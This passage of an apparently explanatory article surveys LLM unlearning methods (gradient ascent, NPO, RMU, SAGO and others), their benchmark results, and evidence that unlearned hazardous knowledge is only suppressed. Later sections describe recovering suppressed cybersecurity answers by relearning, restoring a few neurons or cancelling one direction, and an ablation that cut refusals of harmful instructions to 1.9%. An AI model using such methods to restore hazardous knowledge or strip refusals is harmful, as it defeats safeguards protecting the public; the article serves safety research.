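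This is a reasonable argument for an emergency fix, when a blank answer is better than the alternative. Their further argument that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate ascent is weaker, because the largest model Yin and colleagues tested did worst under joint ascent-descent.

The main objection is that ascent doesn't specify a replacement for the removed behaviour, so the model may give a correct answer, give another harmful one or repeat a single character. This helps explain why NPO could leave 2.5% of answers deceptive on one model and 25% on another. Other uses of negative examples have the same problem. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a baseline that trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers, then reverses the resulting change in the weights. This avoids ascent's unbounded loss but doesn't specify a better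 answer either.

Good examples also now take much less work to obtain than the 2023 argument assumes, and three methods didn't need people to write ideal answers. Tang and Khanna used each model's own neutral answers, Spracklen and colleagues reinforced real package names that the models had already produced, and a single refusal sentence was enough to replace gibberish on OPT-1.3B.

However, a poor replacement can itself harm a model's other abilities. When Tang and Khanna trained their models on correct reference answers that contained no reasoning, the deception largely disappeared, but the models learned to skip their reasoning on other problems too. Their GSM8K scores fell from around 90% to 37% for one model and 76% for the other.

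## How do they compare with more targeted methods?

Most targeted methods keep more general capability than plain gradient ascent when both remove about the same amount of unwanted material. In one direct comparison, ascent reduced a seven-billion-parameter model's MMLU score to chance level, while the best alternatives kept at least 90% of the original score. The gap can be much smaller when ascent is carefully tuned and includes a retain term. The alternatives also have side effects.

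### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the form of ascent that weakens as an example becomes unlikely, is an adaptation of DPO. A forget example is like a rejected answer with no preferred partner, so *Negative Preference Optimization* drops the preferred half of the DPO loss. This leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

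where $p$ is the model's current probability of the whole forget-set answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability of it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss can't go below zero. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = w\,\nabla \log p, \qquad w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

Plain ascent has the same gradient with $w$ fixed at 1. At $\beta = 1$, NPO's weight is 1 when $p$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, 0.18 when $p$ has fallen to a tenth of $p_{\text{ref}}$, and 0.02 at a hundredth. NPO's first step is therefore identical to a step of ascent, and its later steps are weaker.

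The choice of $\beta$ matters because $p$ is the probability of the whole answer. If every token in a 50-token answer becomes half as likely, $p$ falls by a factor of $2^{50}$. The weight is then almost zero at $\beta = 1$, but still 0.06 at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. A variant called SimNPO divides the log-probability by the length of the text and doesn't need the original model.

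In the two-class model where ascent diverges linearly, NPO diverges only logarithmically. With the same assumptions and a learning rate of at most 1,

$$C_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\left(\frac{C_2\,\eta t}{n}+1\right) \le \lVert X(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert \le C_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\left(\frac{C_3\,\eta t}{n}+1\right),$$

where the constants now also depend on $\beta$. The logarithm comes from the weight. Once an example's log-probability has fallen by $s$, the weight is about $2e^{-\beta s}$, so each further unit of movement takes more steps than the last. In a long run, doubling the distance means roughly squaring the number of steps. But the model never stops moving, so NPO delays collapse without ruling it out.

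In experiments by NPO's creators, NPO did much better than ascent on TOFU. Three versions of NPO reached near-perfect forget quality when forgetting 1% of the authors. At 5%, only NPO-based methods scored above the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. After the researchers raised the retain loss weight to 12, it passed even at 90%, with utility above 0.55.

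The retain term also improved forgetting up to a point. In the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased both forget quality and utility. The researchers suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would.

Later papers found a smaller advantage or none. In the Llama-2-7B comparison by Huang and colleagues, NPO's forget quality was 0.0068, compared with 0.0143 for plain ascent. Ascent hadn't collapsed in that run, so NPO had no collapse to prevent, and its weaker updates may have removed less. NPO can still do serious damage in a longer or harsher run. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports that NPO reduced the model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11 in the 5% task.

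### Harmless text beside each forget example

Smoothed gradient ascent adds harmless text to the training target. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget example with $K-1$ harmless texts, chosen from the retain set or written by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate $r$ sets the weights:

$$\text{forget example: } -\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\right), \qquad \text{each harmless text: } -\frac{r}{K}.$$

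A negative weight means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. When $r = 0$, the method is plain ascent. When $r$ is negative, it is a form of joint ascent-descent in which every forget example has its own matched retain examples. For example, with three harmless texts and $r = -0.4$, the forget example has a weight of −1.3 and each harmless text has a weight of +0.1. When $r$ is positive, the method applies ascent to the harmless texts too.

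Given these weights, a negative $r$ makes the ascent stronger, although the name suggests a gentler form. The total weight on descent is also always 1 less than the weight on ascent, so the objective remains unbounded. This may explain the mixed results. When Pang and colleagues made a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model forget a Harry Potter novel, plain ascent raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to about $10^{71}$. Smoothing with $r = -2$ reduced this to about 670,000, which is far lower but still leaves the model useless. Joint ascent-descent kept it at 16.2.

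The damage was milder on Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 47.3 after ascent and 11.5 after smoothed ascent at $r = -0.4$. Average accuracy on nine tests was 0.509 after ascent and 0.568 after smoothed ascent, compared with 0.562 for the original model.

In the 1% TOFU task, the best smoothed run on Llama-2-7B only tied with plain ascent, at a forget quality of 0.0068. The score rose to 0.266 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless texts, but the same change lowered the best score on Phi-1.5 from 0.097 to 0.007, so no source of harmless text was best for every model. Small differences between methods mean little, because the forget set has only 40 questions and the statistical test can return only a limited set of values.

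### Only the tokens that matter

Most words in a forget example contain nothing that needs to be removed. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* therefore separates unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace, from general ones. ChatGPT sorts the words in short texts. For whole books, a small language model called DistilBERT predicts each word from its context, and the method treats correctly predicted words as general.

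Restricting NPO to the unwanted words wasn't enough. Utility still fell by 74% in the 5% TOFU task, because the loss on the general words rose even though the training didn't target them. The full method, targeted preference optimization, therefore trains normally on the general words. It also replaces the loss on the unwanted ones with

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(\bar z_{\text{ref}}-\bar z_\theta)\right),$$

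where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\bar z_\theta$ and $\bar z_{\text{ref}}$ are the average logits of the unwanted tokens in the current and original models. A model can make a token less probable by raising the logits of its rivals, which is how ascent strengthens the runner-up. This loss acts on the unwanted token's own logit, and it fades as that logit falls.

On the 10% TOFU task, the method had the best forget quality of those tested and kept utility at about 70%. It did less well on MUSE. After unlearning the Harry Potter books with a retain term, the model scored 40.2 on related questions, compared with 52.7 for SimNPO and 69.4 before unlearning. On news, the model still scored 54.7 on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, down from 63.7, while a retrained model scored 31.7. Without a retain term, the method's utility was zero on both data sets, the same as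 for plain ascent.

### Only the weights that don't conflict

Other methods change the update after computing it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report based on hundreds of experiments, describes a small test that gives one reason to do this. Unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Little of the effect carried over to languages with other alphabets. The model seemed mostly to lose its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context.

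The report's solution, disruption masking, allows a weight to change only if its unlearning gradient and retain gradient have the same sign. This prevents some of the damage, whereas retain training repairs it afterwards. Removing the part of the update that lies along the retain gradient also helped, but less than masking did. Less successful ideas included deleting neurons that were active only on the forget set and allowing only changes that shrink weights.

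A commenter objected that the unmasked method's settings must have been poor, because its retain loss rose so much in one of the report's plots. One of the researchers replied that a lower learning rate would have reduced the damage but taken much longer. By that account, masking saves computation for a given amount of damage, but the unmasked method doesn't always ruin the model.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, treat retention as the main task and forgetting as a secondary one. They tested two rules for combining the gradients. Let $f$ be the gradient of the forgetting objective, which for ascent is $-g_F$. The first rule, PCGrad, comes from earlier work on training for several tasks at once. If $\langle f, g_R\rangle$ is negative within one module of the network, it replaces $f$ there with

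$$f - \frac{\langle f, g_R\rangle}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\,g_R,$$

which removes the conflicting part, and then adds the retain gradient.

Their own rule, sign-align gradient optimization (SAGO), works on each weight separately, using $f$ where $f$ and $g_R$ have the same sign and $g_R$ where the signs differ. Suppose that for three weights $f = (0.5, -0.4, 0.2)$ and $g_R = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4)$. The inner product is +0.01, so PCGrad detects no conflict and returns the plain sum, $(0.6, -0.1, 0.6)$, which moves the second weight against the retain gradient. SAGO returns $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, which moves no weight against the retain gradient.

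No part of a SAGO update opposes the retain gradient, so a small enough step shouldn't raise the loss on that batch of retained text. Performance on text outside the retain set could still suffer. SAGO doesn't always follow the retain gradient more closely than PCGrad does, although Xiao and colleagues argue that it does. If $g_R = (1, 0.1)$ and $f = (0.01, 1)$, SAGO discards the retain gradient entirely, because all the signs match. In their experiments, though, the average cosine similarity between the final update and the retain gradient was 0.57 for SAGO, 0.52 for PCGrad and 0.42 for the plain sum.

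### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't use the next-token loss at all. It chooses one layer of the network and a random vector $v$, then minimises

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_F) - c\,v\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_R)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for a text $x$, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, $c$ sets the size of the random vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on retention. The first term moves activations on forget text towards a meaningless target, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second keeps activations on retained text close to the original model's. Neither term can fall below zero, so training can converge.

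The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond forgetting* with a close variant that adds the vector to the original activations. With a fixed vector, accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because the updates pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out.

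How well RMU unlearns also depends on the layer it is applied to. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) proposes an adaptive version that unlearned much better in the middle and later layers, where accuracy on the biology questions was 15.6% lower on average than with the original.

### Unlearning without ascent

Huang and colleagues train the model to memorise the forget set even better, then move the weights the opposite way. The memorisation run uses ordinary descent on the forget set, with a KL penalty to keep predictions on retained text stable. If it produces weights $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ from the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the unlearned model is

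$$\theta_{\text{for}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}}).$$

If memorisation takes a single step of plain gradient descent, subtracting its update is exactly gradient ascent: the memorisation step is $\theta_{\text{mem}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \eta g_F$, so $\theta_{\text{for}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\eta g_F$. Over many steps the two methods differ, because ascent computes each new gradient on an increasingly damaged model, and the gradients grow. Memorisation computes them on a working model, so they shrink as the text becomes more predictable.

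The final extrapolation is fast enough that Huang and colleagues produced versions with five values of $\alpha$ in 4.7 seconds and could then pick the best. On TOFU, $\alpha = 4$ gave a forget quality of 0.063 and a utility of 0.650, compared with 0.014 and 0.633 for gradient ascent. Raising $\alpha$ to 8 gave worse results than 4 on both measures.

The advantage was much larger on the MUSE news articles. Ascent reduced the scores on both forgotten and retained knowledge to zero. Extrapolation with $\alpha = 4$ cut the score on forgotten knowledge from 63.9 to 1.6, while the score on retained knowledge barely changed, from 55.2 to 54.9. A model retrained without the articles scored 33.1 on forgotten knowledge, so extrapolation removed far more than deleting the articles would have. That may be fine if the goal is to suppress knowledge rather than to match a retrained model.

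Partial model collapse makes use of a known problem, in which a model that trains repeatedly on its own output gradually loses variety. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause this deliberately, but only for questions in the forget set:

1. Sample several answers to a forget question from the current model.
2. Score each answer by how little it overlaps with the original model's answer.
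3. Choose one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely.
4. Train on the chosen answer, along with ordinary training on the retain set, and repeat.

Suppose the model gives the sensitive answer with probability 0.9, and each round samples two answers and keeps the better one. The sensitive answer is kept only if both samples contain it. If the model fits the chosen answers perfectly, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03 over five rounds. If the probability started at exactly 1, it would never change, because both samples would always contain the sensitive answer.

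Scholten and colleagues prove that the average score converges to its maximum if the original model gives some probability to a top-scoring answer and there are no sampling or fitting errors. They stress that the method doesn't need the true private answer. But scoring requires the original model's answer, which may be the same as the true one if the model has memorised the private text.

On the 10% TOFU task, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, the method offered a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than ascent, joint ascent-descent, NPO and the other methods tested. Scores on MMLU and two science tests hardly changed. However, the replacement answers were often invented facts or gibberish, and only sometimes a phrase such as "The answer is not available". Utility also dropped considerably partway through training before recovering, and sampling new answers required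 extra computation.

### One model, one benchmark

Xiao and colleagues ran many of these methods on the same model, Zephyr-7B, with WMDP texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hazardous questions, where lower is better, and on MMLU, where higher is better. Guessing would give 25% on either.

| Method | Biology questions | MMLU after biology | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU after cybersecurity |
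|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| NPO | 27.1 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| SimNPO | 24.8 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
| Joint ascent-descent | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 28.0 | 50.1 | 27.7 | 57.8 |
| Joint ascent-descent with PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint ascent-descent with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
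| SimNPO with retain term and SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 |

Plain ascent removed the hazardous knowledge by destroying the model. With a retain term added, in joint ascent-descent, the model lost only about four points on MMLU after cybersecurity knowledge was removed, but nearly all of its MMLU performance after biology knowledge was removed, perhaps because biology overlaps more with the other subjects in the test.

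PCGrad and SAGO use the same two losses as joint ascent-descent and change only how the gradients are combined, yet they raise the MMLU score after biology unlearning from 25.1% to 53.0% and 54.1% respectively. Ascent can therefore be compatible with good general capability if something blocks the updates that conflict with retention.

The best methods are less precise than their MMLU scores suggest. Xiao and colleagues also made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget 50 famous people, then tested it on facts closely related to them. The original model's answers scored 85.1 for overlap with the correct ones. SimNPO with both a retain term and SAGO scored highest after unlearning, at 56.9, about a third below the original. Joint ascent-descent scored 15.5 without SAGO and 32.1 with it.

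### LLMU and RMU

The method of Yao, Xu and Liu, usually called LLMU, combines ascent, mismatched answers and a KL penalty. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU (called CUT in an early version), used LLMU as a baseline on Zephyr-7B. LLMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions only to 59.5% and reduced MMLU to 44.7%. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* compared these scores with its own run of RMU on the same model, which lowered biology accuracy to 28.8% and left MMLU at 56.8%.

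This result is surprisingly bad for LLMU, since other researchers have easily used ascent to reduce the same model to guessing on these questions. The LLMU run may have used poor settings, but papers have continued to repeat its scores. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) lists them beside an RMU baseline whose strength its researchers chose by searching a wide range of values.

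Doshi and Stickland (2024) had proposed neither method, so their comparison in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* is more independent. They used Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, with about ten tuning runs for each combination of method, model and data set. They looked for versions that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

RMU usually preserved more general capability than LLMU. Training Llama to forget the WMDP material with LLMU lowered its MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. RMU did better on both the biology and cybersecurity tasks. When the forget set was a broad collection of Wikipedia articles on biology, the two methods did about equally well on these tests.

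The difference was much larger in perplexity on ordinary web text. After the Wikipedia biology task, Zephyr's perplexity rose from 7.9 to 10.3 with RMU and to about two billion with LLMU. Llama's rose from 13.6 to 38.6 with RMU and to 2,870 with LLMU. The models had been selected partly for their MMLU scores, so a reasonable score on that test does not rule out very poor predictions of ordinary text.

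LLMU also removed less knowledge than its low scores on the hazardous questions suggest, because the unlearned models often gave no valid answer, which counted as wrong. When Zephyr did answer a WMDP biology question after LLMU, it was right 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than the original model. After RMU, its valid answers were right 39.1% of the time.

This test wasn't entirely even either. Doshi and Stickland left out LLMU's mismatched answers because their data wasn't in question-and-answer form. To save memory, they trained LLMU with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. They saved LLMU models every 500 steps and RMU models every 50, so they were more likely to miss a good stopping point for LLMU.

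### How fair are the comparisons?

A retain term explains part of the gap between gradient ascent and the more targeted methods. RMU always has one, so the fair comparison in the table is with joint ascent-descent. After cybersecurity unlearning, the two differ by only 2.2 points on MMLU, whereas plain ascent scores 31 points below RMU.

Tuning is a bigger problem. Xiao and colleagues tried to match the methods on forgetting before comparing their MMLU scores. But accuracy on four-option questions stops falling at about 25%, whether a model has lost only the targeted knowledge or can no longer produce a sentence. Joint ascent-descent scored 24.7% on biology, so a much gentler run might have reached about the same score while preserving more general capability.

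Other results on Zephyr-7B suggest that this happened. Dang and colleagues report that ascent with a penalty for drifting on retained text reduced MMLU by about 4–6%, compared with 2.5–3.5% for their RMU-style method and slightly less for NPO and SimNPO. The publicly available model that Gu and colleagues examined scored 42.6% after joint ascent-descent. These runs differed in the type of retain term and the amount of forgetting, but MMLU scores of 25%, 43% and roughly 55% on the same model mean that a table can't give one figure for how much the method reduces general capability.

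The rule for choosing a checkpoint also affects the ranking. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports each method's best checkpoint on TOFU, which favours ascent because its peak is so brief. Huang and colleagues instead score the checkpoint from the last pass. This is closer to what a user without a retrained reference model would get, but it disadvantages any method that needs to stop early.

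Scholten and colleagues made the most systematic effort to tune every method equally, trying 100 configurations of each. However, they measured forgetting by how little a model's answers overlapped with the true ones, which is very close to the score that partial model collapse trains towards. Gibberish gets a perfect score on this measure, but a retrained model does not, because its wrong answers share many ordinary words with the right ones.

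In each of these comparisons except Doshi and Stickland's, the researchers' own method won. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also reports that its new method, which projects updates away from retained knowledge, beats NPO and RMU on Zephyr-7B, with lower accuracy on the hazardous questions and slightly higher MMLU scores. The same baseline can do much better in one study than in another. With RMU, MMLU was 56.8% when the model had to forget both subjects in the study that proposed adaptive RMU, but only 50.1% when it had to forget biology alone in Xiao and colleagues' study.

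### Side effects of the targeted methods

NPO can suppress ordinary words in unrelated text. A model made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere. Scholten and colleagues measured the probability of words from the TOFU forget set where they occurred in Wikipedia articles. Compared with a model trained only on the retained authors, NPO lowered these probabilities by an average of 0.12, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. Partial model collapse did not change them systematically.

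NPO can also make the right answer so unlikely that it stands out. In a multiple-choice test about authors the model had been trained to forget, the correct option often had the lowest probability, even when it was reworded. Someone who knew this could recover the answer by picking the least likely option.

A different problem with RMU-style methods is that the target vector can affect behaviour well outside the forgotten subject. In tests by Dang and colleagues, random vectors usually did little harm, but one unlearned Mistral-7B model was an exception. When asked to label positive film reviews as positive or negative, it gave neither answer 93.2% of the time, up from 0% before unlearning. Another model unlearned with a random vector gave an invalid response to only 0.5% of negative reviews.

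Dang and colleagues then replaced the random vector with directions that represent particular concepts inside the model. Unlearning still worked, but the model's behaviour shifted towards the chosen concept. With a direction for truthfulness, Zephyr's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With a direction for positive sentiment, the share of negative reviews it labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%.

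The effect on refusals was the most extreme. Targeting a direction associated with refusing raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%, while lowering its MMLU score by only 1.3 points. A related method, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one, cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. It also lowered accuracy on WMDP from 58.7% to 38.4%, so someone who tested only for hazardous knowledge could conclude that the model had become safer.

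## Is the unwanted material removed or only suppressed?

These methods mostly suppress the knowledge a model picked up in its original training. Brief further training on some of the unlearned facts usually brings back others, and many unlearned models still assign the highest probability to the right answers. In one careful test, facts that researchers had added later by fine-tuning were much easier to remove. TOFU, one of the most popular benchmarks, consists entirely of such facts, so its results may overstate how well these methods remove knowledge from original training.

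### What would count as removal

A low score shows only that a model didn't answer a particular set of questions correctly. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have learned to give false answers, to answer in an invalid format or to fail on questions worded in a certain way.

Deeb and Roger therefore define removal by what the weights contain. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949, and train and unlearn a model there too. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights in the two worlds should show no systematic difference. Writing $Y$ for the true answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

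$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

By this definition, a model that always picks the wrong year has not lost the fact, because someone could still work out the right year from its answers. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

### How the relearning test works

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for an LLM, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test:

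1. Collect facts that are nearly independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts.
4. Test it on the others.

If unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, fine-tuning on facts unrelated to the tested ones should weaken that tendency for the tested facts too. If the tested facts are gone, this fine-tuning can't restore them.

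Earlier tests often measured how quickly a model relearned the unwanted material. Researchers had no clear standard for judging the results, because even a model that had lost the material would eventually relearn it. Testing the model on facts not used in the retraining largely avoids this problem.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, grouped into ten categories with little in common
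- 785 WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, left over from 3,260 after strict filtering for overlap
- random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

Each run further trained the model, usually Llama 3 8B, on 628 facts and tested it on 157. Unlearning presented the facts as plain sentences, but the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by blocking the format it had trained on.

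### Most facts from pretraining came back

The researchers tested joint ascent-descent, RMU (which scrambles internal activations) and a form of random-label training that taught the model a sentence for each wrong option. Their main comparison included only runs that lowered accuracy on retained questions by 5% or less. Joint ascent-descent and RMU clearly reduced accuracy on the forget set, while random-label training had a smaller effect.

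After the further training, models from every method recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the three sets of facts from pretraining. The original model had the same further training before its accuracy was measured, so practice with the question format can't explain the recovery.

The percentage looks a little higher than it should because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score 52.8%, while guessing would score 25%. The unlearned model would still have regained most of the original model's advantage over guessing, about 79%.

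Relearning still recovered the historical years when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%. It also often recovered the facts after plain gradient ascent, which is joint ascent-descent without the retain term. Badly damaging a model's general capability therefore doesn't guarantee that the unwanted knowledge is gone.

### The corrected birthday experiment

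In the first version of the study, the invented birthdays came back too. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment.

This time, the recovery rate was below 35% for joint ascent-descent and random wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A rate of 35% indicates almost no recovery here. It corresponds to an accuracy of about 35% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, and a model that had never learned them reached up to 31.2% after the same further training.

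Deeb and Roger showed that the relearning test can detect suppressed birthdays by trying it on a model in which the birthdays were sure to survive unlearning. They taught this model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then ran joint ascent-descent on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones, so the unlearning appeared to have worked. Relearning quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The test's failure to recover the birthdays in the main experiment is therefore more convincing evidence that they were removed.

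The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The birthdays were arbitrary, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the exact years of historical events are almost as arbitrary and did come back. Real events also appear in many documents and contexts in a model's training data, whereas each birthday appeared in only a few similar sentences.

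A method that appears to remove facts added by fine-tuning may only suppress facts from pretraining, so success on TOFU, which tests fine-tuned facts, is weaker evidence that a method can remove pretrained ones. Failure on TOFU is still informative, because a method that can't remove these easier facts is unlikely to do better on harder ones. However, the concern about TOFU is based on a single set of birthdays, and other fine-tuned facts may be harder to remove.

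### Fourteen methods and 20 examples

Yin and colleagues ran a broader relearning test on TOFU. They unlearned 20 of the invented authors with 14 methods, including joint ascent-descent, RMU, NPO and seven variants of NPO. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 of the 400 forgotten questions and answers and tested it on others from the same set.

The table shows five of the methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. PDU is another method that works against the forget set while trying to protect retained text. The second column averages four measures of how much forget-set content remained before relearning. The last column shows how closely the answers matched the true ones after relearning.

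| Method | Content remaining before relearning | Utility before relearning | Overlap with true answers after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ascent-descent | 0.357 | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| SimNPO | 0.533 | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| RMU | 0.279 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| PDU | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.428 |

The seven NPO variants, which aim to make forgetting more robust, did no better than NPO itself. Their average overlap after relearning was 0.41, compared with 0.35 for plain NPO.

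These results are weaker evidence of suppression than they might seem, because the relearning and test questions can concern the same author, so the answers in one set can give clues to those in the other. Fluent sentences in the right style also raise the overlap, even if their facts are wrong. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a larger Llama model that had not been trained on the forgotten authors had an overlap of 0.41, the same as the average across all 14 methods here.

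PDU's model was useless before relearning, so some of the rise in overlap must come from the model learning to write proper answers again. Giving the same 20 examples to a retrained reference would separate that effect from recovered facts, but the main comparison doesn't do this. It does show that overlap kept rising towards the original model's level as the number of examples increased to 100.

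Yin and colleagues trace the recovery to how far each method suppresses the right answer. They measured the log-probability of the right token minus that of the most likely alternative. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, this gap was higher after unlearning than in the retrained reference model, so the right token was still too likely relative to that alternative. Models whose gap was further above the reference tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.91 depending on model size.

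They argue that this happens with NPO because its push against the forgotten text fades while the retain term keeps its strength. Training for longer wouldn't help, since the two would still balance at the same point. The argument doesn't cover joint ascent-descent, whose push doesn't fade. Only joint ascent-descent on the eight-billion-parameter model went below the reference, and that model had lost nearly all its utility.

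The researchers' remedy adds a penalty that applies until the gap falls to the reference level. On the smallest model, it reduced average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but it also cut average utility from 0.27 to 0.11 when they scored both sets of models the same way. An overlap of 0.18 may be lower than that of a model that had never seen the authors. If so, the remedy suppresses the answers more heavily but doesn't reproduce the effect of retraining.

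On the MUSE news articles, average overlap after relearning was only 0.053 even without the remedy. This could mean the methods removed more of this material or left the models too damaged to answer.

### Where the answers disappear

A relearning test shows whether facts can come back, but not how the model suppressed them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the mechanism in individual neurons. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the unit is. They studied publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

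A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored little better than guessing on the usual multiple-choice test. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

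That comparison alone doesn't prove that the facts survived. The wrong options may sound less plausible, so even a model that had never read about hacking would rank some of the right answers first. Changing the models directly gave stronger evidence. In several of them, returning a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

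The few dozen restored neurons had probably been blocking answers stored elsewhere, rather than holding the missing facts themselves. In the companion study, erasing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

In two other groups of models, the researchers found that unlearning shifted the internal state in one common direction whenever the models were given a cybersecurity question. When they cancelled this shift, the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the models must still have had most of that knowledge.

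According to 新智元, the unlearned models suppressed answers in two main ways. One was to block them near the output, which happened with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. The right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be overridden in the last layers. Neurons that were active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with TAR.

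This fits how ascent works, because its loss depends only on the final probabilities, and training can satisfy it by suppressing the answer in the last layers. If the suppression uses neurons that respond to all text, it could easily affect other subjects too. Wang and colleagues found that ascent affected the early layers most, which seems to conflict with this explanation. But they estimated where ascent does its damage, and an answer can disappear in a different part of the network from the one that changed most.

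The other methods worked more like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text triggered changes that scrambled the model's processing. They included the methods with the lowest scores on the usual test, so the most successful unlearning by that measure may have depended on a mechanism that someone could disable.

The companion study also shows why precise removal is difficult. One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth gospel. It made the model more likely to answer "John" to both, so deleting it to remove knowledge of the tool could also damage the Bible answer. When the researchers disabled the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. This is closer to real removal because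 the model made a plausible guess.

### Recovery by prompting alone

Users can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten facts without access to the weights. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models seemed to have forgotten information when given standard tests, but not when given reworded questions and strategic prompts.

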